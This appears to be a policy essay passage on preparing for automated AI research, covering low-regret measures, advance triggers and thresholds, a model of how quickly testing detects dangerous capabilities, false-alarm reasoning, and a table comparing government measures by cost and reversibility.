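A low-regret measure has a small *C*, so even a small probability justifies it. The Institute for Progress proposes that steps to prepare for automated AI research should meet five criteria: address only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, cost little or bring clear benefits if the danger does not come, avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, and avoid creating powers that somebody is likely to misuse. Reporting duties and better cybersecurity fit these criteria well. The institute also recommends tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, but these controls cost the sellers money and would be harder to call low-regret.

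For more burdensome measures, a government can agree in advance on a trigger, such as a test result that brings stronger safeguards into force. The debate over how to respond then happens before the result arrives, which shortens the decision lag, as Friedman wanted automatic taxes to do. A trigger also protects companies from premature alarm, because the safeguards don't take effect until someone observes the result.

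A poorly chosen trigger can miss an advance. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the bill would probably still have missed the model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, although voters have less control over an agency than over a legislature.

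The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to write thresholds for automated AI research. Crossing one would prompt officials to consider moving staff and computing power towards safety work and wider use of AI. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but nobody can say whether that result should have led to action, because the institute has not yet said what number would count as crossing a threshold. The decision lag will also remain if officials only have to consider a response.

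### What testing can and cannot detect

A trigger for action can't work faster than the tests it depends on. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how long testers take to notice that AI has crossed a danger threshold. It places dangers on a scale from 0 to 10, sets the threshold at 5 and assumes that AI advances by one point per time step. If tests have the same detection rate *k* at every level, the probability that testers have still not noticed the crossing when AI is *x* points past the threshold is e<sup>−*kx*</sup>.

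Bova and colleagues compare a programme with one that tests four times as intensively. Their figures match rates of about 2 and 0.5.

| Testing | Intensive: average delay | Intensive: chance of missing the crossing | Light: average delay | Light: chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same effort at every level | 0.5 steps | Almost zero | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Little testing above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% | 1.27 steps | 40% |

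The delays are averages over only the advances that testers notice, which is why the light programme's delay falls in the second row even though it misses far more advances. If AI takes four months to advance one step, testers in the intensive programme notice after about two months and those in the light programme after about six. Open models catch up in 4 to 7 months, so the light programme's delay could use up most or all of the time for preparing.

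If testers check only for the most severe dangers, officials have no warning that AI is approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near current abilities and tests of more severe ones. They also find that starting late costs more, because testers have to build the same tests in less time and know less about the trend. Competition between companies tends to reduce spending on tests, which is a reason to have testers inside government, where nobody is trying to meet a release date.

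The model is simple, and its developers say its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They could not calculate detection rates for real tests. They also assume that tests never produce false alarms, so the model covers only late detection.

False alarms affect decisions under the threshold rule. Suppose officials put the probability of an advance at 5%, and an independent test detects 90% of real advances but also gives a positive result for 10% of false ones. A negative result cuts the probability to 0.6%, so officials can drop even measures with a 5% threshold. A positive result raises it to 32%, just short of the 33% threshold for a costlier measure. A second positive result, from an equally accurate test with different weaknesses, raises it to 81%. Two tests can therefore prevent both a premature ban and a long delay if testers can run them within weeks.

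The table compares measures that governments and other institutions could take, starting with those that have the smallest downside if the advance is not real. Most entries are judgements.

| Measure | Cost if the advance is not real | Loss if the measure comes late | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering models and reporting incidents | Paperwork for a few developers | Officials lack a record of earlier incidents | Easy to repeal |
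| A trigger for stronger safeguards | Little, unless a false alarm sets it off | Officials argue about the response while the capability spreads | Easy if an agency can update it |
| Testing staff inside government | About $84 million a year for CAISI | Years of recruiting while models improve | Easy to cut, slow to rebuild |
| Checks on synthetic DNA orders | Work for makers and customers, with some benefit against other threats | Nobody can recall material already delivered | Easy |
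| Faster patching and recovery plans | Staff time, partly repaid by stopping ordinary attacks | More months of exposure | Easy |
| Suspending a model on a company's servers | Customers lose access, including security teams | Misuse continues in the meantime | Quick, but customers may not return |
| Banning the release of a model's weights | Researchers and defenders lose a free tool | Nobody can withdraw weights after release | The ban is reversible, a release is not |
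| Closing a professional training programme | A shortage of staff lasting years | Some people train for work that AI can do | Takes years |
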